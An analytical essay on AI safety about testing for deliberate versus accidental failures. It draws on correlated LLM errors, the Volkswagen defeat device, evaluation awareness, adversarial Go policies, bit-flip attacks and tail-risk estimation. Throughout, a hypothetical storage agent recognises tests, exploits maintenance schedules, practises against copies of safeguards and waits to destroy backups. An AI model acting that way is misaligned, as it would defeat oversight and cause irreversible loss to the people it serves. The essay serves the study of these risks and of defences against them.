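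A wider study of AI-written code also found a limited benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

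### Models that share errors

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs.

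Some of this agreement may come from errors in the official answers, since every good model will be marked wrong in the same way when the official answer is wrong. But the pattern also appeared when Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared their ratings with human ones.

When models share errors, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

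*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models (GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model) on 568 forecasting questions. According to the paper, the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the variance of the error by 67% if their errors are independent, but by only 15% if the correlation is 0.77.

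Shared errors matter for safety when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. So a company that asks a second model to approve the storage agent's deletions would get less protection than it expects, even if neither model has a hostile aim.

These results make accidents look more dangerous than the calculation with three independent copies suggests, but not equivalent to attacks. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but still on only about one input in 800. The shared mistakes occurred on inputs that were hard to get right, regardless of how much harm a failure there would do. An opponent could exploit the same mistakes far more efficiently. In the experiment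 by Ron and colleagues, about one random input in 2,400 triggered the most common shared failure, but someone who understood the geometrical mistake could construct such an input on purpose.

### One method for safety and security?

Accidents and attacks often arise from the same weaknesses, so some engineers want to analyse both with one method. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, propose that security analysts examine how the structure of the whole system allows vulnerable states that threats can exploit, instead of concentrating on threats as the cause of losses. Leveson (2020) adds that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability. A system can suffer a loss even when every part works as its designers specified, for example when a delete command runs correctly but nobody should have issued it.

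In the storage example, the vulnerable state is that one account can delete every copy without anyone else's approval. A mistyped path, an attempt to cut costs or a hostile plan could then cause a total loss. Requiring a second person's approval before anyone deletes the last copy blocks all three routes, and the company does not need to know which was the most likely.

*SAFE and Secure* describes a hazard analysis called SAFE, which combines the kind of adversary model that security analysts use with the fault categories of safety engineers. Analysts can then consider an error's effect on a component separately from its cause. For example, a controller that receives a false temperature reading will overheat the tank whether the sensor broke or an attacker replaced the reading.

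Accidents and attacks can be analysed in the same way but still need different defences. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. This makes sense for accidents, since a stopped train is usually safe. But an opponent who wants to stop the trains only has to corrupt one of the programs. Driscoll warns of a similar weakness in systems where healthy computers vote out a faulty one, because a Byzantine fault can make the healthy computers vote out each other. A designer who wants to protect against both accidents and opponents therefore has to consider who might benefit from the safe response.

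The deeper disagreement is about probabilities. Safety engineers often use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines the estimates. After the United States government applied the method to bioterrorism, Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that such uses are generally unjustified. Unlike earthquakes or worn-out valves, terrorists look for information and compare attacks before they choose one.

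Suppose a company has ten machines and turns off the deletion lock on one of them each night for maintenance, in random order. An analyst who does not know the order estimates that an attack on any one machine has a 10% chance of finding the lock off. This is correct for a mistyped command that reaches a machine at random, but an agent that can read the maintenance schedule will find the lock off every time. The analyst cannot see this risk in the 10% figure, because the figure accurately describes the machines.

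Defenders of the method replied that no single approach was likely to be adequate for terrorism, and that intelligence analysts could account for what terrorists know when estimating the probability of each attack. Brown and Cox (2011) answered that this may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't. In the example, an analyst who knows that the agent can read the schedule will correctly raise the estimate to 100%, but one who doesn't know the schedule exists can't make that correction, however carefully he thinks about the agent's knowledge.

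A company can follow Young and Leveson's proposal, looking for vulnerable states and removing them, without estimating how likely anyone is to exploit them, so Brown and Cox's objection does not count against it. The objection becomes a problem when the company cannot remove all the vulnerable states and has to rank them. For accidents, it can rank them by past failure rates and likely damage, with an allowance for common causes. For a hostile agent, past rates are little help, and it is better to rank the states by whether the agent could reach them, given everything it can see and do. The storage agent reads the logs, the permissions and the maintenance schedule every day as part of its job, so it may well have more information about the current weak points than the people who assess it.

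## Why does passing tests say less about a deliberate failure?

Companies usually estimate a failure rate by running a system many times and counting the failures. Suppose the company tries its storage agent on 3,000 clean-up jobs before giving it real data, and the agent never deletes anything it should keep. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare fault might not have come up. If p is the failure rate per job, the earlier formula for independent actions gives a probability of (1 − p)^n that n jobs all succeed. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher failure rate, all n jobs would succeed less than 5% of the time, so statisticians take 3/n as a 95% upper bound, which is 0.1% for 3,000 jobs.

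In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon who has seen no cases of a particular complication in 100 operations can rule out only rates above 3%.

A bound of 0.1% on the failure rate offers little protection if the system acts often. An agent that fails on one job in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but it will fail about 100 times in a million real jobs. To support a bound of 10^-9, the base rate in the earlier calculations, the company would need about 3 billion jobs without a failure. At one job a second, that would take about 95 years.

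### Testing ordinary software for very rare failures

Some aircraft equipment has to meet requirements this strict. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test software that must have at most a 10^-9 probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Showing by the 3/n rule that the software meets the requirement would take about three times as long, even if it never failed.

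Some engineers hoped to save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to about 0.08% as the programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

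Testing takes much less time if a system handles few inputs in normal use and testers can run them quickly. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, waiting for one failure at the required rate takes only about 1.3 years. But testers must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. A storage agent might do only one clean-up a day, but simulating a realistic copy of the company's machines would probably take far longer than a tenth of a second.

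Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering other evidence, such as redundancy and good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence supports a claim only up to some level of reliability. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these often still fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement.

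Faster computers have since made longer tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their own argument, Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate a great deal of testing, but they think other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, because the achievable bound depends on the system and the available evidence.

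Even when software has no aim, testing can rule out common accidents but not very rare ones. When failures are deliberate, testing may not rule out even common ones.

### The assumption that fails

The 3/n rule applies to future use only if the system fails as often in use as it did in the tests. When failures are random, testers can nearly meet this condition by choosing test jobs that resemble the real ones. An agent that misreads one file path in a thousand will do so whether or not the files matter. Tests can still miss accidents that happen only in unfamiliar conditions, as with the image classifier that relied on rulers to identify tumours. More varied tests would help, because the classifier makes the same mistake on the same picture in tests and in use.

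A deliberate failure depends on what the system would gain. If the hostile storage agent deletes dummy files in a test, it gains nothing and loses the company's trust. If it can tell tests from real work, it will never delete the wrong files in a test but may do so at the first good opportunity in real work. The 3/n rule still gives a correct bound on how often the agent fails in tests, but no bound on how often it fails in real work.

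Suppose the company initially sees a 1% chance that the agent has a random fault that strikes one job in a thousand, and a 99% chance that the agent works perfectly. After 3,000 clean test jobs, the chance of the fault drops to about 0.05%. Now suppose there is instead a 1% chance that the agent is hostile and recognises every test. Such an agent is just as likely as a harmless one to pass, so the company should still see a 1% chance that it is hostile, however many tests it passes.

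More realistic tests help catch both random errors and deliberate failures. To catch a random error, a test must include the conditions that cause it. A test of a hostile system must also be realistic enough that the system cannot recognise it as a test.

### The Volkswagen emissions tests

In the United States, carmakers must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles meet emission standards and get the agency's certificate before selling them. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold certain diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. The cars met the standards in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

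More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped. If regulators had tested a thousand of these cars and all had passed, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of cars that broke the limit, even though every car had the same kind of software.

FOX 9's *Volkswagen pleads guilty to evading U.S. pollution rules* credits researchers at West Virginia University with finding that Volkswagen cars' emissions differed between official tests and real-world driving. Volkswagen at first denied using software to cheat the tests, then admitted it in September 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company disclosed a second set of engine settings that it intended to run only during certification tests.

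The EPA issued its notice of violation on September 18, 2015. About 590,000 of the cars were sold in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

The software followed a rule that people at Volkswagen had chosen, so the case is not evidence that an AI system would develop such a rule by itself. But the tests would have failed to detect the rule for the same reason no matter where it came from.

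The researchers' remedy was to measure the cars in ordinary use. That works for cars because each journey does only a little harm, so regulators can measure the pollution and order repairs before most of the harm occurs. It would not work for an agent that waits for a chance to destroy all the company's data, because its first failure in use would already be a catastrophe.

### What recognising a test proves

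During tests, language models sometimes write that the situation looks artificial. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

Measuring whether a model can tell tests from real tasks requires including both. A model that labels 90% of tests as tests has not distinguished them from real tasks if it also labels 90% of real tasks as tests. Counting how often a model says it suspects a test is also unreliable. It may say so because similar remarks appeared in its training text, or it may recognise a test and not mention it.

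A model that reliably recognises tests may still behave the same way in real use, just as a careful driver may drive the same way with or without an examiner in the car. Different behaviour in tests also doesn't prove a hostile aim. A model might treat an artificial scenario as fiction and answer more freely than it would in real work, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. To show that a model hides a deliberate failure, researchers would need evidence that it recognises the test, that it acts differently because of this, and that its behaviour in real use serves an aim its principals would reject.

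A hostile system would also need to be extremely good at recognising tests to pass many of them. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in the rest. In 3,000 tests, it would be caught about 30 times. Even with 99.9% recognition, it would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. To have an even chance of passing them all, it would have to miss no more than about one test in 4,300.

These figures assume that the model's mistakes are independent and that testers notice every bad action. If only one type of test fools the model and the testers never use that type, they learn nothing from its average accuracy at recognising tests. But the calculation gives a reason to run many different realistic tests even when a model recognises most of them, because each one it fails to recognise could expose it.

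### Are malign failures easier to see from the inside?

Testers can inspect a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as well as its behaviour. Christiano argued in 2018 that inspecting activations should be much more promising for malign failures than for benign ones.

Developers train neural networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's settings to improve its performance on training examples. Christiano thinks nothing else makes the network intelligent. If part of the network never does anything during training, gradient descent can't improve it, so that part can't be intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, because the system has to pursue the wrong goal competently. He concludes that such a failure must use parts of the network that were already active in training, but under conditions that now lead them to do harm.

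This would make the inspectors' job much easier, because they could look for the relevant parts while the system handles ordinary training data, without having to consider every situation it might meet. They can't rely on this for a benign failure, which may come from a part that did nothing until an unfamiliar input activated it.

Christiano illustrates the idea with aliens who breed humans in a simulation to solve mathematical problems. The humans always solve the problems, so tests of their behaviour suggest they are reliable. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape. Christiano calls the example exotic and somewhat implausible, but expects a similar pattern in more ordinary cases. He thinks a model that would fail malignly under certain conditions must in some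 sense be checking for those conditions during training.

The storage agent might destroy the data only once, but to choose the right day it has to keep checking whether that day has come. An inspector who could recognise the check would have thousands of chances to see it. The Volkswagen software also had to check for signs of a test before responding to one. Someone able to read the code could have found the second calibration without measuring any exhaust.

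In a comment, Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, doubted the argument. He took it to assume that AI systems would not generalise well beyond their training data. He had some sympathy with that assumption but was not confident in it, especially for systems with general intelligence. He thought that inspectors cannot limit themselves to familiar situations if a system can behave intelligently in new ones.

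Christiano answered that he did not assume this. He said that a network may behave intelligently in new situations, but the parts that make this possible must have done something useful in training, because training made them intelligent. Shah replied that this made sense, and that he had taken Christiano to mean that a network could not be intelligent outside its training data at all.

The reply does not answer another of Shah's objections. He thought inspection adds safety but probably cannot guarantee safety, because inspectors can't be sure their tools will reveal every possible failure in a form they understand. Christiano also sees this difficulty. He thinks understanding a model's thoughts in depth probably requires being much smarter than the model, so he hopes to have other AI systems help inspectors.

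He also warns against routinely using inspection to correct a model. If developers repeatedly find suspicious patterns and train them away, they may remove the patterns they understand and leave the rest. Unless the developers have great confidence in their tools, he would treat even one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

I find Christiano's argument convincing for abilities but weaker for aims. The storage agent needs the same skills for honest work as for an attack, such as finding every copy of a file and checking which ones it can delete, so an inspector will see those skills in use every day. The aim that would direct them against the company is harder to find, because it could take up much less of the network or even come from instructions the agent reads after training. So malign failures should leave more traces than benign ones, but the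 traces may look like ordinary competence.

### Estimating the risk of a failure nobody has seen

Developers can also search for failures directly through adversarial training, in which they look for inputs that make a model behave badly and then train the model to handle them. However long they search, they may miss some. In Christiano's illustration, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. Searching twice as fast would find only one more failure in the same time.

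The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without finding an input that causes one. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant and a detector that judges whether the assistant's proposals would cause large-scale harm. The aim is to calculate how often the detector would raise an alarm on a given range of inputs, even if alarms are too rare to appear in billions of tests.

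Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is independently active on one input in a hundred, the probability of an alarm is 10^-40. Researchers can estimate this probability by measuring how often each feature is active, without seeing all 20 active together. But if the features tend to occur together, the estimate could be far too low, as with the company's three copies of its data.

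A small logic problem shows how such estimates work. It has five variables that can each be true or false, and three conditions that each rule out one in eight of the possible combinations. If the conditions were independent, about 67% of combinations would satisfy all three. In the Center's example, 20 of the 32 combinations do, or 62.5%. The estimate is close, and it doesn't require finding a combination that works. With hundreds of variables, nobody could check every combination, but the estimate would still be easy to calculate.

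For a neural network, the simplest version of the method follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Each layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another. The method tracks the average of each number, how much it varies and how it varies with the others. At every layer, it approximates the true distribution of values with a bell-shaped one. The final layer contains the detector's output, so the approximation there gives the estimated probability of an alarm.

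The Center considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each number. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next repeats the calculation and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. If the method cannot track the calculation, it treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree only half the time.

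Calculating such probabilities exactly is probably infeasible in general, since it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The Center argues that rough estimates are enough for deliberate failures. Catastrophic actions are so complex that a benign system is extremely unlikely to take one by accident, while a hostile system sometimes chooses to. Even a hostile system that is very good at recognising tests should occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its failure rate in tests might be tiny, but it would still be much higher than a benign system's, so a rough estimate could tell them apart.

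This requires a detector with some chance of recognising the catastrophic action. The Center's default plan is to use a weaker AI system that its developers trust and give it more time to examine each proposal. If the weaker system cannot understand some catastrophic actions at all, and the stronger system can recognise this, a hostile system could look as safe as a benign one. False alarms could also hide the difference if they are more common than a hostile system's mistakes.

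So far, the method is mostly a research plan. In the experiments the Center describes, it did no better than importance sampling, an established technique that tests unusual inputs more often than they occur naturally and then corrects the result for this.

The testers' range of inputs may also be incomplete. If the storage agent knows that the engineer will be on a plane next Tuesday and the testers do not, they may not include that situation, and even an exact calculation over their inputs would then miss the attack. The Center hopes eventually to include everything the AI system knows about its future inputs in the estimate, which would require a way to extract that knowledge from the system.

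## How much more damage does a search do than chance in experiments?

Researchers have compared random disturbances with the most harmful ones on the same kind of system. In one experiment, choosing the disturbance made almost no difference. In another, a guided search found failures about 3,000 times as fast as random trials.

### Removing nodes from a network

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, so most nodes had roughly four. In the second, new nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, so a few hubs became very well connected while most nodes had few links. Physicists call this kind of network scale-free.

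The three physicists removed nodes either at random or in order, starting with the best connected. They measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random left this average unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the evenly wired network, the choice of nodes made little difference.

Random removal does little harm to a scale-free network because it mostly hits nodes with few links, and few paths run through those. An attacker with a map of the network can remove the hubs first.

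Longer paths only slow communication down, but breaking into small fragments is worse. The scale-free network broke up after losing about 18% of its nodes when the best-connected ones were removed first. When nodes were removed at random, it shrank gradually and showed only a faint sign of breaking up at about 75%, roughly four times as many nodes. The evenly wired network broke up at about 28%, with similar results for both kinds of removal.

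On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing a random 2.5% did not change the average path length between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5%, about 155 nodes, more than tripled it. When about 3% were removed in this targeted way, the network broke into pieces. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* reports a similar contrast in a simulated network that lost 2% of its nodes. According to *Modelling Selforganization and Innovation Processes in Networks*, food webs also hold together much longer when species disappear at random than when the most connected species disappear first.

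Some network researchers have since argued that few real networks closely fit the mathematical definition of scale-free. But even without an exact fit, targeted attacks do more damage than random failures wherever a few nodes matter far more than the rest and an attacker can tell which ones they are.

### Flipping bits in a neural network

A neural network's learned settings, its weights, are stored as bits in computer memory. A hardware fault can flip a bit by accident, and an attacker can sometimes flip one on purpose. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) compared random and deliberate flips in an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and has about 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Flipping 13 bits chosen by a search program lowered it from about 70% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

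Each chosen flip therefore lowered accuracy by about 5.3 points and each random one by about 0.006, a ratio of roughly 900. The comparison is rough because the damage from several flips doesn't simply add up.

There are about 10^94 ways to choose 13 bits out of 93 million, so the program could not have found a harmful set by trying them blindly. It had full access to the weights and could calculate which ones mattered most. A larger classifier with 204 million bits was no safer, since 11 flips were enough to ruin it. Training a network to withstand flips did not help either, because many other vulnerable bits remained.

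A search's advantage over chance depends on how the computer stores the network's weights. The classifier used 8 bits per weight in a format that limits how much one flip can change a weight. In the more precise floating-point format, flipping one particular bit can make a weight many orders of magnitude larger. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping this bit in one randomly chosen weight could ruin the network. If each weight has 32 bits, about one random flip in 32 hits such a bit, so it takes only a few dozen random flips to do the damage a search does with one.

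More recent experiments on language models found the same contrast. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single well-chosen flip can reduce the accuracy of several large language models to nearly zero. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers randomly flipped about 3 of every 10,000 bits in a small language model with 125 million parameters, which is probably more than 100,000 flips per trial. In most of the 500 trials, the model still predicted text about as well as before, but in 26 (5.2%) its predictions collapsed. The researchers traced some of these collapses to a single bit.

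A language model can survive an enormous number of random bit flips, but flipping a single bit can sometimes ruin it. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that the harm depends heavily on the bit's position within a number. Flips in the highest-order bits did the most harm, while flips in the low-order bits, which change a number only slightly, did relatively little.

Accidents can also hit a critical spot repeatedly without any search. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated chip defects in 7,664 training runs of language models. The models tolerated infrequent faults, but even moderate rates of faults in certain critical circuits could make training fail. Unlike a random flip, a permanent defect can corrupt the same kind of calculation again and again.

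### Why random noise needs to be so large

A small change to a picture can also make an image classifier fail. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how much larger a random change has to be than a deliberately chosen one to cause a failure.

A digital image is a list of d numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in each colour, so we can treat it as a point in a space with d dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and an image gets a new label when it crosses a boundary. The smallest change that alters the label follows the shortest line to the boundary. This line has length r.

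Random noise moves the image in a random direction. If the boundary is nearly flat, only the part of the movement that runs along the shortest line brings the image closer to it. A step of length 1 has d components, whose squares add up to 1. In a random direction, each square is 1/d on average, so the typical component along any one line is about 1/√d. The noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the shortest line:

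length of random noise ≈ √d × r

To cause a mistake, random noise would have to be about √d times as large as the best-chosen change, where d is the count of numbers in the image. √d is 10 for an image with 100 numbers and about 400 for the photographs in the experiments. In one example, the random noise that made the classifier mistake a cauliflower for an artichoke was plainly visible, while the smallest chosen change was far fainter.

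The rule fails if the boundary curves sharply near the image, because many directions might then lead across it. Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four combinations of classifier and image collection, limiting each search to m randomly chosen directions. For such a search, the formula gives √(d/m) × r. The measured averages were within about 10% of this, even when the search could use only 1% of the directions, which suggests that the boundaries were fairly flat. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi 2018) extended the square-root rule to other common kinds of random noise and confirmed the predictions on image classifiers.

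### Finding an agent's rare failures

The network and bit-flip experiments compared how much damage each kind of disturbance did. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) instead compared how long it takes to find any failure, which is closer to the earlier calculation with a base rate ε.

The DeepMind experiments used agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. Each run started with a random track or body position, and a failure meant hitting a wall or falling over. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. Testers would have needed over 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, which is more runs than the agent had in all of its training.

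The researchers then trained a separate network to predict from the starting conditions whether the agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. To search for failures, they drew many starting conditions and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent didn't fail, they drew a new set.

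| Agent (median of five) | Random runs to find a failure | Guided runs to find a failure | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The search's advantage over chance is about 7.6 bits of optimization for the driving agent and 11.6 bits for the humanoid. The search used only starting positions that could come up in the random tests, so every failure it found could also have happened by chance.

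The savings in time were smaller, because the researchers also had to train the predictor. With training included, the guided search was 27 times as fast as a random search for driving and 61 times as fast for the humanoid. A random search took 77 hours on average to find a humanoid failure, while the guided one took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training.

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting positions that had caused failures in training. This usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but for one agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle all of those positions and still failed on others. The predictor did better because it could identify new positions that resembled the old ones.

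This method works only if weaker versions of an agent fail in ways similar to the final version. That is plausible for falling over but less so for a deliberate failure, since an early version of the storage agent might have had no hostile aim, or no ability to act on one.

### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

Go is a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays it far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could find out how it would respond in any position, but could not read its weights.

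The best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But it lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by drawing it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

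An ordinary opponent of the same general skill is a more informative comparison here than random moves. The adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would almost never beat a superhuman program, so practically all of its success came from choosing moves that exploited KataGo's particular weakness.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training, which made the attack harder but did not stop it. The repaired program defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the repaired versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One of them won 56% of games against the May 2024 network while KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that another won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 positions per move and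 27% at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

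The other defence was to build a Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network. An adversary trained to exploit it won 78% of games, so the ring-shaped weakness did not come only from KataGo's original network design. Tseng and colleagues suspect it comes from training a program mainly against itself.

*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines the two designs. The network loses less often to an existing adversary, which succeeded 70.44% of the time before the change. But Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a fairer test would use an adversary trained against the new network. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's vulnerability to such opponents among the known flaws of Go programs, citing earlier attacks.

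*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern outside games. The researchers trained an attacker against a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the program cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but when the researchers trained the attacker again, it found a new weak point.

Defending against a known attack took little computing power in the Go experiments. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that finding a much wider variety of attacks, with little computing power, might eventually be one way to make a program robust.

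### Would an AI system have the same advantage?

The ratios in these experiments measure different things, such as nodes removed, accuracy lost or runs needed, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also don't show how often an AI system would look for harm, because the researchers built their searches to look for it. Researchers tend to study systems in which they expect a weakness, so the difference between search and chance may be smaller in a typical system.

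An AI system that worked against its principals would also usually have only part of the information it needed, whereas the network attacker had a complete map and the bit-flip program could read every weight. Partial information still helped a great deal in the image experiments. A search limited to 1% of the possible directions needed a change about ten times the minimum, but this was still about 40 times smaller than random noise.

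Partial knowledge helped less in Go. The original adversary, which trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer-based program in 2.5% of games. The adversary trained against that program won 78%, even though the program examined far more positions per move in those games. A weakness can carry over from one system to another, but it is much easier to exploit with access to the target.

A hostile system might also get only one attempt, if its principals would shut it down after a failed attempt. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, a single guided run would make the median humanoid fall about 3% of the time and the median driving agent crash about 20% of the time. A search limited to one attempt would therefore probably fail, but it would still be hundreds or thousands of times as likely to succeed as a random run.

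Practice could make up for having only one real attempt. The Go adversaries could lose any number of training games without consequence because they played against a copy. The storage agent could practise the same way if the company gave it a test environment with working copies of its alarms and permissions. Without that environment, it would have to predict how the safeguards would respond, and a wrong prediction could expose it.

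It would also have to avoid being noticed. *SilentStriker* (2025) suggests how much harder this makes an attack. An earlier attack could ruin a language model with as few as three flipped bits, but the model then often produced nonsense, which made the attack easy to detect. An attack that kept the text fluent while making the answers much less accurate needed about 50 flips, roughly 17 times as many but still a tiny number for a model with billions of parameters. The Go adversaries did not have to hide their attack. People can easily learn to recognise it, so a human supervisor with the power to override KataGo's moves could have prevented many of the losses.

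Finally, the targets in most of these experiments did not change during the attack, whereas principals who notice an attack can respond. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that principals could often block a repeat with little effort, but that would be too late if the first successful attack had already destroyed all three backups.

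## Does maximizing a harmless goal also lead to extreme states?

The searches in those experiments found harm because researchers had designed them to. But Scott Garrabrant warned in *Optimization Amplifies* that any optimization, hostile or not, "messes with small probabilities and errors drastically". If so, a system with a harmless goal might also reach a catastrophic state.

In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how this could happen. Russell writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of them. He compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, so his food turned to gold too.

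Russell says only that maximizing an objective "often" leads to extreme states. If the objective leaves out a variable, the system has no reason to protect that variable, and it has a reason to change it only if the change improves the score.

### When does a high score go with harm?

Suppose a system ranks its options by a proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. Let h be the share of all catastrophic options that rank in that top fraction. The probability that the system picks a catastrophic option is then:

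ε × h / q

If q is 1%, the risk depends on h as follows.

| Share of catastrophic options in the top 1% (h) | Probability of picking one, if ε = 10^-9 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 1 in a billion |
| 50% | 50 in a billion |
| 100% | 100 in a billion |

If catastrophic options score no better or worse than the rest, 1% of them rank in the top 1%, and the risk stays at ε however small q gets. If they all score near the very top, each halving of q doubles the risk, until the system has only catastrophic options to pick from.

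Suppose the company asks its storage agent to give files clearer names. The clarity of a name doesn't depend on how many copies of the file exist, so even a very thorough search for good names would not endanger the backups. If the company instead asks for a lower storage bill, every deleted copy improves the score.

A proxy that is safe under a weak search can also become dangerous under a stronger one. The agent's first savings might come from compressing old logs and deleting temporary files, which puts no data at risk. After that, only the copies are left to cut. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes four ways selecting for a proxy can go wrong and suggests they tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. A company that saw only harmless savings in a short trial would therefore learn little about what the agent does next.

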